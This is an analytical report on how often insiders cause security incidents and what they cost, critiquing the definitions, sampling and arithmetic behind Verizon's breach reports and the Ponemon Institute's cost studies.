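# How often insiders cause security incidents, and what those incidents cost

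## Who counts as an insider and what the figures can measure

An insider is a person whom an organization has given access to its systems or data, such as an employee or a contractor. Some insiders steal customer lists or sabotage servers. Others email a file to the wrong address or leave a database open to the internet, and a mistake can do as much damage as a theft. Researchers, insurers, regulators and consultancies have long tried to count these incidents and estimate their cost. Their results differ widely, in part because they define insiders and incidents differently. Companies have now begun to give access to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on computer systems using permissions people grant them. The record of human insiders is a natural place to look for evidence of how often trusted access leads to harm.

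### CERT's definitions

Much of the field borrows its terms from CERT, a research program at Carnegie Mellon University that has studied insider cases since 2001. *Insider threats in Cyber Security* (Mazzarolo and Jurcut, 2019) gives CERT's two main definitions. A malicious insider is an employee, contractor or business partner, past or present, whom an organization allowed to use its network, systems or data, and who deliberately misused or exceeded that access and so damaged the confidentiality, integrity (accuracy) or availability of its information. An unintentional insider has the same relationship to the organization but, by acting or failing to act without malicious intent, causes harm or substantially raises the chance of serious harm later. Many studies call this person a negligent insider.

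The definition of a malicious insider requires damage, while the definition of an unintentional insider requires only a risk. A developer who leaves a database open for a month therefore counts as an unintentional insider, even if no stranger ever finds it. An employee who intends to steal the same database does not count as a malicious insider if the theft has not yet happened.

Sources also disagree on whether former staff are insiders. Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021), in *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider*, CERT's handbook for companies, define an insider as anyone who "has or had" authorized access, so former staff count. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual count by the American telecoms company, classes former employees as outsiders and puts business partners in a separate category. Sources differ, too, on whether an insider threat must be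 malicious. Homoliak, Toffalini and colleagues (2018), in *Insight into Insiders and IT*, reviewed more than 200 works and found that most existing definitions of "insider threat" implicitly require bad intent, while others include accidents. In *Decoding Insider Threat*, SANS, a security training organization, notes that the phrase means deliberate harm in everyday speech but that official definitions are broader.

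### Rule-breakers and stolen logins

Suppose an employee who wants to finish a report at home emails customer records to a private account. This is convenience misuse, which means knowingly breaking the rules to make work easier. The act looks malicious under the definition that Mazzarolo and Jurcut quote, because the employee intentionally misused access and confidentiality suffered. It does not look malicious under the glossary of Gardner and colleagues, which requires "intent to harm". *Unintentional Insider Threats* (2014), by the CERT team at the Software Engineering Institute, adds that a person can knowingly break a rule without malice. Its example is a guard who skips the badge check and lets in someone who sets the building on fire.

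Homoliak and colleagues list other names for such people: "underminers", who ignore security policy to make their lives easier; "over-ambitious" staff, who bypass it to get more done; and "samaritans", who hack into a system because the approved way of fixing it is too slow. The typologies they draw on class all three as unintentional insiders. That grouping is defensible as a judgment of character, but it hides a practical difference. A reminder to check the address line may help a clerk who misdirects an email, but it will do nothing for an employee who knowingly breaks the rule. Intent is also hard to read from a computer log, because an employee who sends files home to work on them leaves the same entry as one who plans to take them to a rival.

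Stolen logins raise a different problem because they involve two people, the thief and the login's owner. In one case in the Software Engineering Institute's collection, hackers posing as a healthcare company's IT department persuaded a doctor to hand over a username and password, which may have given them access to patients' records. The hackers were outsiders, but the institute counts the doctor as an unintentional insider. Of the 110 unintentional cases in its collection, 44 involved phishing (messages that impersonate a trusted sender) or similar deception. Some of the taxonomies that Homoliak and colleagues survey also class the thief as a kind of insider, a "masquerader" who acts under another person's name, as opposed to a "traitor" who uses their own login. The Ponemon Institute, an American research firm, includes credential theft in its estimates of what insider incidents cost.

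Whether it makes sense to count stolen logins as insider incidents depends on the question. They are good evidence of how much damage a thief can do with an account that has wide access, but poor evidence of how often trusted people do harm. The account's owner was deceived or, if the thief got the password from another hacked website, did nothing.

### One firm, five totals

An invented haulage company with ten security incidents in a year shows how much these choices affect the count. For each of five definitions, all close to ones in use, the table marks the insider incidents with a 1.

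| Event | Current staff, intent to harm | Same, plus former staff and partners | Current staff, any motive | Current and former staff and partners, any motive | Same, plus stolen logins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales manager takes the customer list to a rival | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sacked administrator logs in and deletes staff records | – | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Technician at the outside IT supplier steals card numbers | – | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
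| Clerk emails the payroll file to a stranger | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Developer leaves a database open and a stranger copies it | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Planner sends customer files to a private account to work at home | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Outsider tricks a dispatcher out of a password and reads customer records | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| Outsiders use a software flaw to steal customer records | – | – | – | – | – |
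| Outsiders lock the servers for ransom; no data leave | – | – | – | – | – |
| Outsiders flood the website until it fails | – | – | – | – | – |
| **Insider total** | **1** | **3** | **4** | **6** | **7** |

Insiders caused either 10% or 70% of this company's incidents, depending on the definition used, and both figures are correct. Two of the definitions give similar totals, three and four incidents, but the only incident they share is the sales manager's theft. Two studies can therefore publish similar figures for largely different sets of incidents.

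The share of events attributed to insiders also depends on which events are counted. Verizon defines an incident as a security event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information asset. A breach is an incident in which disclosure of data to an unauthorized party is confirmed, so exposure alone does not count. All ten events at the haulage company are incidents, but only seven are breaches, because the deleted staff records, the locked servers and the flooded website involved no confirmed disclosure. Current staff caused four of the ten incidents (40%) and four of the seven breaches (57%). In their glossary, Gardner and colleagues use "data breach" in a broader, legal sense that includes the destruction or loss of personal data, so the administrator's deletion of staff records would count as a breach.

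### Shares and incidence

Most headlines about insiders report a share, the percentage of all recorded breaches or incidents that insiders caused. A share doesn't directly measure how common insider incidents are, because it also depends on how many incidents outsiders cause. Suppose 1,000 companies suffer 100 breaches in a year, and insiders cause 20 of them, each at a different company. The insider share is 20%. The next year, outsiders cause 180 breaches instead of 80, and insiders again cause 20, each at a different company. The insider share falls to 10%, even though insider breaches still affect 2% of the companies.

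Incidence is the percentage of all organizations that have such an event in a year. In the example, it is 2% in both years. Calculating it requires data on companies that had no such event, which a collection of breach files does not include. Verizon warns in an appendix to its report that finding ransomware in 48% of breaches does not mean a company has a 48% chance of being hit.

The two measures can differ widely within the same survey. The U.S. State of Cybercrime Survey, which CERT ran with the Secret Service and other partners, asked about both. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022), between 34% and 55% of responding organizations reported an insider incident in editions from 2004 to 2018. Gardner and colleagues report that in the 2017 survey, respondents knew or suspected that insiders caused 20% of electronic crime events. These figures are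 compatible because a company with one insider event and four outside attacks counts fully toward the incidence, but only one of its five events counts toward the insider share.

Incidence figures, which count affected companies, rise with company size even when staff are equally reliable. If each employee independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an incident in a year, a firm of 50 people has about a 5% chance of at least one, and a firm of 5,000 has a chance above 99%. Estimating the risk of trusting one more person, or one more agent, requires a rate per person, which these figures do not provide.

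### What an incident costs

Cost per incident is the average cost of one event. Annual cost is that average multiplied by the number of events in the year, and the two can move in opposite directions. A company that records eight insider incidents at an average of $50,000 has an annual cost of $400,000. If the company then buys better monitoring, detects small mistakes it used to miss, and records sixteen incidents at an average of $30,000, its cost per incident falls by 40% while its annual cost rises to $480,000. Insiders may have caused the same incidents as before, with the company now detecting more of them.

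An "average" cost can be a mean or a median, and the two can differ widely. If five incidents cost $5,000, $8,000, $10,000, $12,000 and $965,000, the mean (the sum divided by the number of incidents) is $200,000, and the median (the middle value) is $10,000. The median is the better guide to what a typical incident costs. An insurer paying for all five needs the mean because, unlike the median, it gives the total bill when multiplied by the number of incidents.

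The mean is also the harder of the two to estimate. Suppose one incident in a hundred costs $10 million and the other 99 cost $10,000 each. The true mean is then $109,900. A study that samples 20 incidents at random will miss the expensive kind about 82% of the time and report a mean of $10,000. If it catches one, it will report $509,500. Both figures are far from the true mean, and a change from the first to the second between two editions of a study would look like a steep rise in costs.

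### From event to record

Insider incidents appear in statistics only if people notice them, trace them to an insider, and report them to whoever keeps the count, and some incidents drop out at each step.

Insider incidents are hard to notice because insiders are supposed to be on the system. Homoliak and colleagues observe that many attacks by malicious insiders are harder to detect than those by outsiders. Mistakes can also stay hidden. Verizon points out that security researchers often find databases left open by accident and try to warn the owner, but nobody knows how many less scrupulous people had already copied the data. Once an incident is noticed, tracing it to a person depends on logs and the investigators' skill. Verizon treats an unknown culprit as unmeasured and leaves it out of the sample, so its shares describe only breaches with a known actor. Respondents may also wrongly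 blame insiders when a survey accepts suspicions, as the State of Cybercrime Survey did.

Whether organizations report insider incidents depends on the law and on embarrassment. Gardner and colleagues say that decision makers hesitate to share insider cases even within their own organization, and the Software Engineering Institute found companies reluctant to report unintentional incidents. Many jurisdictions require companies to disclose leaks of personal data, but companies usually have no such duty when a product design is stolen.

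There is little reason to expect all types of event to go unrecorded at the same rate, so the records may distort the proportions as well as understate the totals. In an invented example, insiders commit 100 thefts and make 100 damaging mistakes. Companies notice half of the thefts, trace 60% of those to an insider and report half of the traced thefts, so 15 are recorded. Mistakes are easier to spot in this example, since the wrong recipient often writes back. Companies notice 80% of them, trace 90% of those and report 75% of the traced mistakes, so 54 are recorded. Malice caused half of the events but accounts for 22% of the records. The actual rates are unknown, so a recorded split between malice and error is less reliable than its decimal places suggest.

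The main sources of evidence record events at different points along this path. Verizon pools case files from investigators, police forces and insurers. The Ponemon Institute asks companies what their incidents cost. Regulators receive legally required notifications, while national surveys also cover businesses with no incidents to report. Insurers learn of losses when clients file claims. CERT and fraud examiners collect cases that have been investigated, and a few very large incidents are documented at length in public records.

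## Verizon's count of breaches by insiders

By Verizon's count, insiders took part in 12% of data breaches in the year to October 2025, down from 18% a year earlier. Most of those insiders had made a mistake. The figure comes from the 2026 edition of the company's annual report, which covers 31,861 incidents, including 22,625 breaches, at organizations in 145 countries. Both the 12% and the fall depend heavily on who sends Verizon records, and the latest edition included a very large batch of outside attacks, so neither is a plain measurement of how employees behave.

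### How Verizon builds the dataset

Almost a hundred organizations contribute data. According to Verizon, they include firms that investigate breaches, police forces, insurance brokers and reinsurers. Verizon adds cases from its own paid investigations and cases that have become public. Some contributors instead supply background data, such as phishing test results, which Verizon analyzes separately.

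Contributors describe events differently, so every record has to fit a common coding scheme, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing (VERIS). A VERIS record has fields for who caused the event (an external actor, an internal actor or a business partner), what they did, what equipment or people it affected, and whether it harmed the confidentiality, accuracy or availability of data. The actions that matter most for insiders are error and misuse. Verizon defines an error as anything someone does, or leaves undone, "incorrectly or inadvertently". Misuse means using entrusted resources or privileges for a purpose other than the intended one, whether or not the person means harm. If a clerk accidentally emails the payroll file to a stranger, the record will have an internal actor, an error of the type called misdelivery, and a loss of confidentiality.

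Verizon then keeps only records of confirmed incidents that include at least one known type of action. Each record must also have at least seven coded details across 34 fields, but Verizon makes exceptions for confirmed breaches, so a breach can enter the dataset even if the contributor knows little about it. This matters for ransomware cases, in which it is often unclear what the thieves took.

Verizon sorts the records into "patterns", which are groups of similar events, and machine-learning models do much of the sorting. Nearly all insider breaches fall into two patterns, Miscellaneous Errors and Privilege Misuse. Lost devices go into a separate pattern with stolen ones, according to Verizon's *Incident Classification Patterns*.

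One breach can have several actors, actions or motives, so the percentages in a chart can add up to more than 100. The denominators also change from chart to chart, because Verizon leaves out records that lack the relevant detail. It knows whether the actor was an insider in 22,345 breaches, and 12% of those, about 2,680, involved one. It knows the insider's role in only 1,000. Verizon counts every breach once, whatever its size, so a letter posted to the wrong patient counts the same as the breach at the clothing retailer Hot Topic, which affected 57 million customers.

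### Mistakes and misuse

Errors caused 1,750 breaches and misuse caused 766. Another 88 breaches involved lost or stolen assets, and insiders caused about 77 of them. Adding those 77 to the errors and misuse gives roughly 2,590 breaches, or 11.6% of those with a known actor, which agrees with Verizon's 12%.

Errors account for 7.7% of all 22,625 breaches and misuse for 3.4%. Verizon rounds these to 8% and 3% at the front of its summary, but its chapter on misuse gives "nearly 9%" and "just under 4%". Verizon does not explain the difference. The chapter may use a different denominator, since dividing each count by the roughly 20,100 breaches that involved neither error nor misuse gives 8.7% and 3.8%, each about an eighth larger than the share of all breaches.

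Misdelivery, which means sending data to the wrong recipient on paper or electronically, made up 61% of errors. Misconfiguration made up 13%, and a typical case is a database that someone puts on the internet without access controls. Loss made up 11%, and publishing errors, in which someone places private data on a public server, were nearly as common. Misdelivery accounted for 88% of errors in government, as might be expected of offices that send so many letters. Verizon attributes 91% of government errors to carelessness and only 1% to inadequate processes. That split is open to question, since an office that mails thousands of letters without checking the addresses arguably has an inadequate process.

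Verizon's dataset contains almost no mistakes that broke systems without exposing data. Of the 1,757 incidents in the Miscellaneous Errors pattern, all but seven are breaches. Accidentally deleting a working database counts as an incident under Verizon's definition, and Verizon notes that accidents rather than attacks caused many of the year's newsworthy outages. Organizations in 145 countries surely made more than seven such mistakes. The rest are probably missing because disclosure laws mainly concern personal data, which featured in 98% of the error breaches. The dataset is therefore close to useless for estimating how often insiders damage systems by accident.

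Verizon also found a "human element" in 62% of breaches, a figure that is easy to mistake for a count of breaches by insiders. Errors can account for only about eight percentage points of it. In most of the remaining cases, outsiders presumably deceived an employee or used an employee's login.

### Misuse for convenience

Verizon gives convenience as a motive in 60% of misuse breaches, so misuse is not always malicious. Financial gain was a motive in 33%, espionage in 4%, a grudge in 4% and fun in 2%. For an insider, espionage often means taking proprietary data to a competitor.

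Excluding breaches motivated by convenience leaves about 40% of the 766 misuse breaches, or roughly 306. That is about 1.4% of all breaches in the dataset. The estimate holds only if breaches with unknown motives have the same mix of motives as the others, and Verizon does not state how many had a known motive.

The breakdown of who commits misuse rests on 89 of the 766 breaches. Ordinary users account for 54% of those 89, with developers, system administrators and managers among the rest. Even if the 89 were a random sample, the margin of error on that 54% would be about ten percentage points either way. The sample is probably not random, because investigators are more likely to note a culprit's job in cases they examine closely.

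Verizon counts convenience cases, such as an employee emailing files home, as breaches because the employee knowingly broke the rules on handling data. This is a broad use of the term, since the employee already had permission to see the files and the only new holder may be the company that runs the personal email account. Some of these files may later leak, but the typical case puts the employer at risk more than it causes a loss.

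Deliberate theft, by contrast, is easy to miss, because the thief uses access that the employer granted. Verizon recommends reviewing the recent activity of departing employees who had access to sensitive data, and reports that this check "has caught numerous breaches in our dataset". Companies that skip it presumably miss some thefts. The figure of 306 therefore covers only recorded malicious breaches, and the true number could be much higher.

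### Where the insider cases come from

In Verizon's data, the insider share of breaches is 44% in public administration, 22% in education, 19% in healthcare, 12% in finance, 5% in manufacturing and 1% in retail. The retail figure is about eight insider breaches in a year for the whole sector. Shop workers are unlikely to be that much more careful than civil servants, so differences in reporting are a better explanation.

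Public administration had 2,410 breaches, so insiders took part in about 1,060 of them. The sector accounted for 11% of all breaches in the dataset but about 40% of insider breaches. Verizon cautions that a limited number of contributors supply government data, and that government bodies often have to report more types of incident in greater detail than private companies do. Without public administration, the insider share of breaches would be about 8% instead of 12%.

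The same few contributors may have shaped the figures on motive. Internal actors appear in 44% of government breaches and errors in 31%, so misuse probably accounts for most of the 13-point difference. That would be about 300 breaches, or some 40% of all misuse in the dataset. In government, 82% of misuse was "data mishandling", which covers sending information through unapproved channels and storing it against the rules. Much of the year's misuse for convenience could therefore come from a few public-sector sources.

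Verizon attributes 100% of the 7,152 breaches at organizations with fewer than 1,000 employees to outsiders and none to insiders. Employees of small organizations also send emails to the wrong people, so their insider breaches must be either missing from the data or recorded elsewhere in it. Some may be among the 15,006 breaches at organizations of unknown size.

### Did insider breaches decline?

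The cover of the 2026 edition shows misuse falling from 8% of breaches in the 2024 edition to 7% in 2025 and 3% in 2026, and errors falling from 25% to 12% to 8%. The raw counts do not support the conclusion that employees have become more honest and more careful.

The 2024 edition of Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report covered 10,626 breaches, according to ASIS International's *Verizon DBIR* (2024), a summary by an association of security professionals. For that edition, Verizon's *Miscellaneous Errors* reports 2,671 error breaches, and Verizon's *Privilege Misuse* (2024) reports 854 misuse breaches. Verizon (2025) announced a total of 12,195 breaches for the next edition. The error and misuse counts for that edition can be estimated from the rounded shares in Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025), which are 12% for errors and 6% for misuse. The cover of the 2026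 edition gives the 2025 misuse share as 7% instead of the 6% originally printed.

| Edition | All breaches | Errors | Misuse | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10,626 | 2,671 (25%) | 854 (8%) | 7,101 |
| 2025 | 12,195 | about 1,460 (12%) | about 730 (6%) | about 10,000 |
| 2026 | 22,625 | 1,750 (8%) | 766 (3%) | 20,109 |

Between the 2024 and 2026 editions, the number of misuse breaches fell by only 10%, while the number of breaches involving neither error nor misuse nearly tripled. If the total had stayed at 10,626, the 766 misuse breaches in the 2026 edition would have been 7.2% of all breaches. The drop in recorded misuse breaches therefore explains less than one percentage point of the fall in misuse's share of breaches from 8.0% to 3.4%, and the growth of the dataset explains the rest.

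For errors, the same calculation gives 16.5%, about halfway between the 25.1% of the 2024 edition and the 7.7% of the 2026 edition, so the growth of the dataset explains about half of the fall. It would explain about three-quarters if the calculation enlarged the total before reducing the number of errors.

Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, the number of breaches involving errors and misuse appears to have risen slightly, while their shares of all breaches fell. Verizon says errors caused breaches "slightly more often than last year", which matches the count but not the share.

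System Intrusion, a pattern of complex attacks by outsiders that includes most ransomware, accounted for 83% of the growth in the dataset. MOREnet's *Verizon 2024 Data Breach Investigation Report* (2024), a summary by a network provider for Missouri schools and libraries, lists 3,803 of these breaches in the 2024 edition. The 2026 edition has 13,758. Verizon explains that it recruited more contributors and got better at collecting records in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns and from the activity of ransomware groups. Attacks may also have become more common, but the published figures don't show how much of the increase came from better collection.

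Some of the ransomware victims may not be real. Criminal groups publish lists of the organizations they claim to have hit, and Verizon notes that they reuse old breaches and invent new ones to build a reputation. When Verizon compared such lists with payments to the groups' cryptocurrency wallets, the median group had received payments from only about 9% of its claimed victims. The comparison is rough, partly because groups sometimes leave victims who pay quickly off their lists. Verizon concludes that a significant percentage of the entries could be fabricated. Any fabricated entries in the breach count would lower the insider share further.

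The number of error breaches fell by about a third between the 2024 and 2026 editions, but 2024 is a misleading starting point. Verizon counted about five times as many error breaches in the 2024 edition as in the one before, and said its data-sharing partners accounted for at least part of the rise. Insiders' share of all breaches also rose in that edition, from 20% to 35%. Verizon's *VERIS Actors* attributes this partly to new contributors that documented mandatory breach disclosures, and says 73% of the insider breaches were errors.

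Regional figures also suggest a change in contributors. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) found that insiders caused 49% of 6,005 breaches in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, which Verizon treats as one region. In the 2026 edition, their share was 20% of 6,060. The number of insider breaches there fell from about 2,940 to about 1,210, and a growing dataset cannot explain the fall because the region's total hardly changed. In the rest of the dataset, which includes records with no known region, insider breaches rose from roughly 800 to roughly 1,500. Employees' behavior is unlikely to have improved so much in one region while worsening so much elsewhere. The same result would occur if a source of European disclosure records shrank or dropped out, although Verizon does not report that this happened.

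The motives for misuse have changed even more abruptly. In the 2023 edition, convenience was a motive in 3% of misuse breaches and espionage in 5%, according to Verizon's *Privilege Misuse*. In the 2024 edition, Verizon did not list convenience, and espionage had risen to 46%. In the 2026 edition, convenience is at 60% and espionage at 4%. The number of misuse breaches also rose from 288 to 854 between the 2023 and 2024 editions. These changes are too sudden to be explained by a change in employees' character.

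Although misuse barely declined overall, recorded theft for money may have fallen by two-thirds while cases motivated by convenience increased. Financial gain was a motive in 88% of misuse breaches in the 2024 edition, which would be about 750 cases, and in 33% in the 2026 edition, which would be about 250. Verizon attributes some of the recent decline in misuse to changes in its contributors and in their ability to detect and report malicious insiders. Because the figures change so much when the contributors do, they are not good evidence that malicious insiders have become either rarer or more common.

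### Rule-breaking and AI tools

Most rule-breaking never becomes a recorded breach. Companies find some of it with data loss prevention software, which detects sensitive files leaving approved systems. Contributors that work with this software or study employees' behavior have told Verizon for years that a small group of people commits many of the violations, even when the violations are accidental. Verizon does not publish the size of the group or its share of violations.

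An average rate per employee is misleading when a few people commit most of the violations. Suppose 1,000 employees commit 100 violations in a year, an average of one for every ten people. If 20 of them commit 80 of the violations, those 20 average four each, while the other 980 average one for every 49 people. Retraining all 1,000 would then be a poor use of time. Employees who commit many violations may be reckless, or their jobs may give them more chances to break a rule, such as by sending customer files all day. Verizon's description does not distinguish between these explanations.

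Verizon also worries that outsiders could blackmail high-risk employees into helping them. One contributor, NetClean, whose software covered almost 270,000 machines, found that about one in 500 employees had used a work computer to view compromising material, such as extremist or exploitative content. Verizon does not report how many of these employees were actually blackmailed.

Employees' unauthorized use of AI tools is a fast-growing form of misuse for convenience. According to Verizon, 45% of employees now use AI on company devices at least once every 15 days, up from 15% a year earlier, and 67% of users reach AI services through non-company accounts. At the average company, more than 15% of users also ran unauthorized AI extensions in their browsers. These extensions often collect the contents of the pages users visit, which may include pages on internal company sites.

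Sending data to unauthorized AI services is now the third most common non-malicious insider action in the data loss prevention records, and its share has quadrupled from the year before. In the 858,440 such events Verizon examined, source code was the most common type of data, followed by images and structured data such as tables, and 3.2% of the events involved research or technical documents. An employee who pastes code into a chatbot to find a bug gives that code to an outside company, possibly under terms the employer never agreed to.

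These events are policy violations that software detected, and Verizon does not include them in its breach count. They outnumber the 766 misuse breaches by more than a thousand to one, although the two figures come from different sets of companies. The comparison gives some idea of how much unauthorized data movement the breach statistics leave out, but it cannot show how much harm results, because Verizon does not report whether anyone misused the data that reached the AI services.

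### North Korean IT workers

In recent years, North Korean IT workers have used stolen identities to get remote jobs at foreign companies, mostly in programming and data engineering. The employer ships a laptop to a local accomplice, who keeps it running alongside others in a "laptop farm", and the worker operates it from abroad. Experts told Verizon that some employers were surprised to find these recruits among their top performers.

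Verizon estimates that the workers have used about 15,000 possible stolen identities and that a typical worker uses three to five at a time, which gives 3,000 to 5,000 workers. Verizon calls this a rough calculation and puts the number in the low thousands, with considerable uncertainty. The calculation assumes that all 15,000 identities were in use at once. If workers replace their identities when an employer becomes suspicious, there are fewer workers than it implies. Many employers may still be affected, because one worker can hold several jobs. Victims are hard to count directly because companies have no duty to disclose that they hired such a worker. Amazon alone reported blocking more than 1,800 infiltration attempts, though one applicant can make many.

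Most of the activity Verizon reviewed aimed to raise money through salaries. Some industry sources suspect that the workers also open the way for state hackers, but Verizon could not substantiate this. It is unclear how to count such workers in breach statistics. They are insiders because the employer gave them access, but they obtained it under a fake identity. If the worker does the job, the company may see no breach, even though an impostor has been reading its files.

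### The biases Verizon acknowledges

Verizon makes "no claim that the findings of this report are representative" of all breaches. It calls its data a convenience sample, meaning it takes the records it can get, and discusses three sources of bias.

The first is chance, since any sample differs somewhat from the population it comes from. Verizon puts the margin of error at 0.9 percentage points either way for figures that use all the breaches, and wider for smaller groups. The fall in the insider share from 18% to 12% is far too large to be due to chance. But the margin covers only random variation, and would be just as narrow if the contributors had sent a badly skewed set of cases.

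The second bias, and the most serious for insiders, is skewed selection. Verizon says that publicly disclosed breaches are more likely to enter its dataset and classified ones less likely. It also warns that a common type of attack, such as ransomware, can be overrepresented because samples are so plentiful. It tries to offset these problems by drawing on many kinds of contributors and having subject experts review the findings.

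The third is confirmation bias. Verizon searches its entire dataset for interesting patterns, so it has no separate data to test whether a pattern is real. It calls its work exploratory and leaves proof of causes to controlled experiments. Testing whether insiders have really become less of a problem would require records collected in the same way from the same organizations each year, but Verizon's contributors change over time.

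## The Ponemon Institute's estimates of what insider incidents cost

The Ponemon Institute estimates what insider incidents cost in two recurring studies, one on insider incidents and one on data breaches of all kinds. In the 2026 edition of the insider study, it estimates an average cost of $19.5 million a year per organization. That average covers only organizations that had insider incidents, and nearly a quarter of it comes from outsiders using stolen logins. The institute relied on cost estimates from staff and did not check them against company accounts. The average is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary company should expect to lose.

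### The parts of the $19.5 million

The Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) covers 354 organizations in North America, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia-Pacific. DTEX, which sells software for monitoring employees' behavior, sponsored the report. The institute counts any insider event that diminishes an organization's core data, networks or systems, as well as credential theft. For each type of incident, it gives an average number and an average cost, and multiplying the two reproduces the total cost.

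| Type of incident | Incidents per organization per year | Cost per incident | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent insider | 13.8 | $747,107 | $10.3 million |
| Malicious insider | 6.3 | $742,125 | $4.7 million |
| Credential theft | 5.3 | $842,462 | $4.5 million |
| **All** | **25.4** | **about $766,000** | **$19.5 million** |

Without credential theft, the total falls to $15.0 million. Malicious insiders account for $4.7 million, or 24% of the published figure. The $4.7 million is the cost of a year's worth of malicious incidents, but the institute's summary is easy to misread because it calls this the average cost "per malicious or criminal incidents".

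The institute's examples of negligence include forgetting to install software updates and failing to follow the organization's policies on confidential data. The category therefore probably covers convenience misuse, which Verizon counts separately from errors. DTEX, the sponsor, puts the third category, credential theft, under "outsmarted employees" in its press release *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026). That label makes an outsider's attack sound like something an insider did.

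### How the institute makes its estimates

The Ponemon Institute's *Cost of Insider Threats* (2020), the third edition of the study, gives the fullest account of the method. The institute first recruited 204 organizations that had each suffered at least one significant insider incident in the previous 12 months. Because the study excluded organizations with no incidents, it cannot measure how often incidents occur, and its averages would overstate the expected loss of a company that does not yet know whether it will have one.

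Researchers then interviewed 964 people, nearly five per organization, including heads of security, IT managers and technicians. They asked about seven activities: monitoring, investigation, escalation (alerting managers and organizing a first response), incident response, containment, follow-up analysis and remediation (repairing systems and restoring data).

For each activity, the interviewee estimated direct spending by marking a point on a printed line between a lower and an upper limit. If the limits were $0 and $300,000, a mark a third of the way along would mean $100,000. Interviewees could change the limits at any time. They then separately estimated indirect costs, such as staff time, and business lost through damage to the organization's reputation. The institute estimated revenue losses partly from the "lifetime value" of an average customer, which is what the organization expects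 to earn over the whole relationship.

The institute says the line protects confidentiality and leads more people to answer. That is plausible, since a manager may be more willing to mark a line than to hand over accounts. But people who have no idea what an investigation cost can still mark the line, and the limits printed on it may influence where they mark it.

The costs covered only four consecutive weeks, and the institute scaled them up to a year, in effect multiplying them by 13. Suppose 13 companies each have one $100,000 incident a year, and a researcher picks four consecutive weeks at random for each company. On average, one of the 13 incidents falls within the chosen weeks. Scaling turns its cost into $1.3 million, the other 12 companies show no cost, and the average is $100,000, which is correct. If companies instead choose weeks in which something happened, the average could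 be as much as 13 times too high. The institute does not explain how it chose the weeks.

The incident counts cannot have been scaled up the same way, because the smallest count at any organization was one a year, and a count multiplied by 13 would be at least 13. The institute apparently combined 12 months of incidents with four weeks of costs, without explaining how.

The cost of each incident also includes a share of the organization's general spending on monitoring. In the 2020 edition, that share was $21,538 for a negligent incident and $21,857 for a malicious one. The two figures are close because a company pays for monitoring software whether or not anyone misbehaves. The average cost of an incident therefore overstates what a company would save by preventing one.

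The institute acknowledges some of these weaknesses, stating that its sampling is not scientific, that nobody can calculate margins of error from the data, and that its sample probably leans toward companies with more mature security programs. It did not test whether companies that declined to take part differ from those that agreed.

The next edition, the Ponemon Institute's *2022 Cost of Insider Threats Global Report* (2022), used the same method and again describes the printed line, the four weeks and the absence of accounting records. It also repeats much of the earlier text, including parts that no longer applied. Its section on limitations gives the number of participating companies as 159, the figure for 2018, although the 2022 edition had 278. The same passage in the 2020 edition gives 507 companies, although that edition had 204.

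Later editions keep the definition of an incident, the seven activities and the rule that every organization must have had an incident, but the number of people surveyed rose sharply after 2023. The Ponemon Institute's *Cost Of Insider Risks Global Report* (2023) drew on 1,075 interviews at 309 organizations. According to DTEX's *Ponemon Cybersecurity Report* (2025), the 2025 study used responses from 8,306 people at 349 organizations. For the 2026 edition, the institute reports interviewing 8,750 people at 354 organizations, or about 25 at each.

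DTEX says that work took two months. Holding 8,750 interviews in that time would mean about 200 every working day, and some smaller participants may not have 25 IT staff to interview. The institute has probably replaced many of the meetings with questionnaires. If so, the change could have affected the answers, which makes comparisons between the 2023 edition and later ones less reliable.

### A gap of 1,500 incidents

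An average of 25.4 incidents per organization across 354 organizations implies a total of about 8,990, but the institute reports 7,490, or 21.2 per organization. The institute does not explain the difference in its summary.

Applying the institute's percentages for each type to the lower count gives an annual cost of about $16.2 million instead of $19.5 million. The difference of $3.3 million is larger than the $2.1 million increase the institute reports from the previous edition, so costs might have fallen if the lower count is used.

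Another figure supports the higher count. The institute reports that 68% of organizations had more than 20 incidents. In the 2022 edition, 67% did, and the average was between 24 and 26. An average of 21.2 would be surprisingly low for such a similar distribution, so the total of 7,490 may be wrong, or it may leave out some incidents counted in the averages.

The table below compares the editions. The figures for 2018 come from ObserveIT's *The Real Cost of Insider Threats in 2018* (2018), a summary by that year's sponsor. Most of the figures for 2025 come from the Ponemon Institute's *The Security Risk Organizations Should Not Ignore* (2025), which gives no cost per incident. The negligence figure for 2023 is the annual cost divided by the number of incidents.

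| Edition | Organizations | Incidents reported | Incidents per organization | Negligent, cost each | Malicious, cost each | Credential theft, cost each | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 159 | 3,269 | 20.6 | $283,281 | $607,745 | $648,846 | $8.76 million |
| 2020 | 204 | 4,716 | 23.1 | $307,111 | $755,760 | $871,686 | $11.45 million |
| 2022 | 278 | 6,803 | 24.5 | $484,931 | $648,062 | $804,997 | $15.4 million |
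| 2023 | 309 | 7,343 | 23.8 | about $514,000 | $701,500 | $679,621 | $16.2 million |
| 2025 | 349 | 7,868 | 22.5 | – | – | $779,707 | $17.4 million |
| 2026 | 354 | 7,490 | 21.2 | $747,107 | $742,125 | $842,462 | $19.5 million |

In its 2025 summary, the Ponemon Institute cites the rise in the number of incidents it analyzed, from 3,269 in 2018 to 7,868, as evidence that insider incidents are increasing. The number of organizations it studied also more than doubled, so incidents per organization rose only from 20.6 to 22.5, but they had been falling since 2022.

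The counts and averages agree in the 2018 and 2020 editions. They first differ in 2022, for credential theft. The institute reported 1,247 credential thefts at 278 organizations, or 4.5 each, but published an average of 5.7. It then announced that credential thefts had "almost doubled" from an average of 3.2 in the previous edition, although by the reported count they had risen by about 40%. The higher average also added about $1 million to the estimated annual cost.

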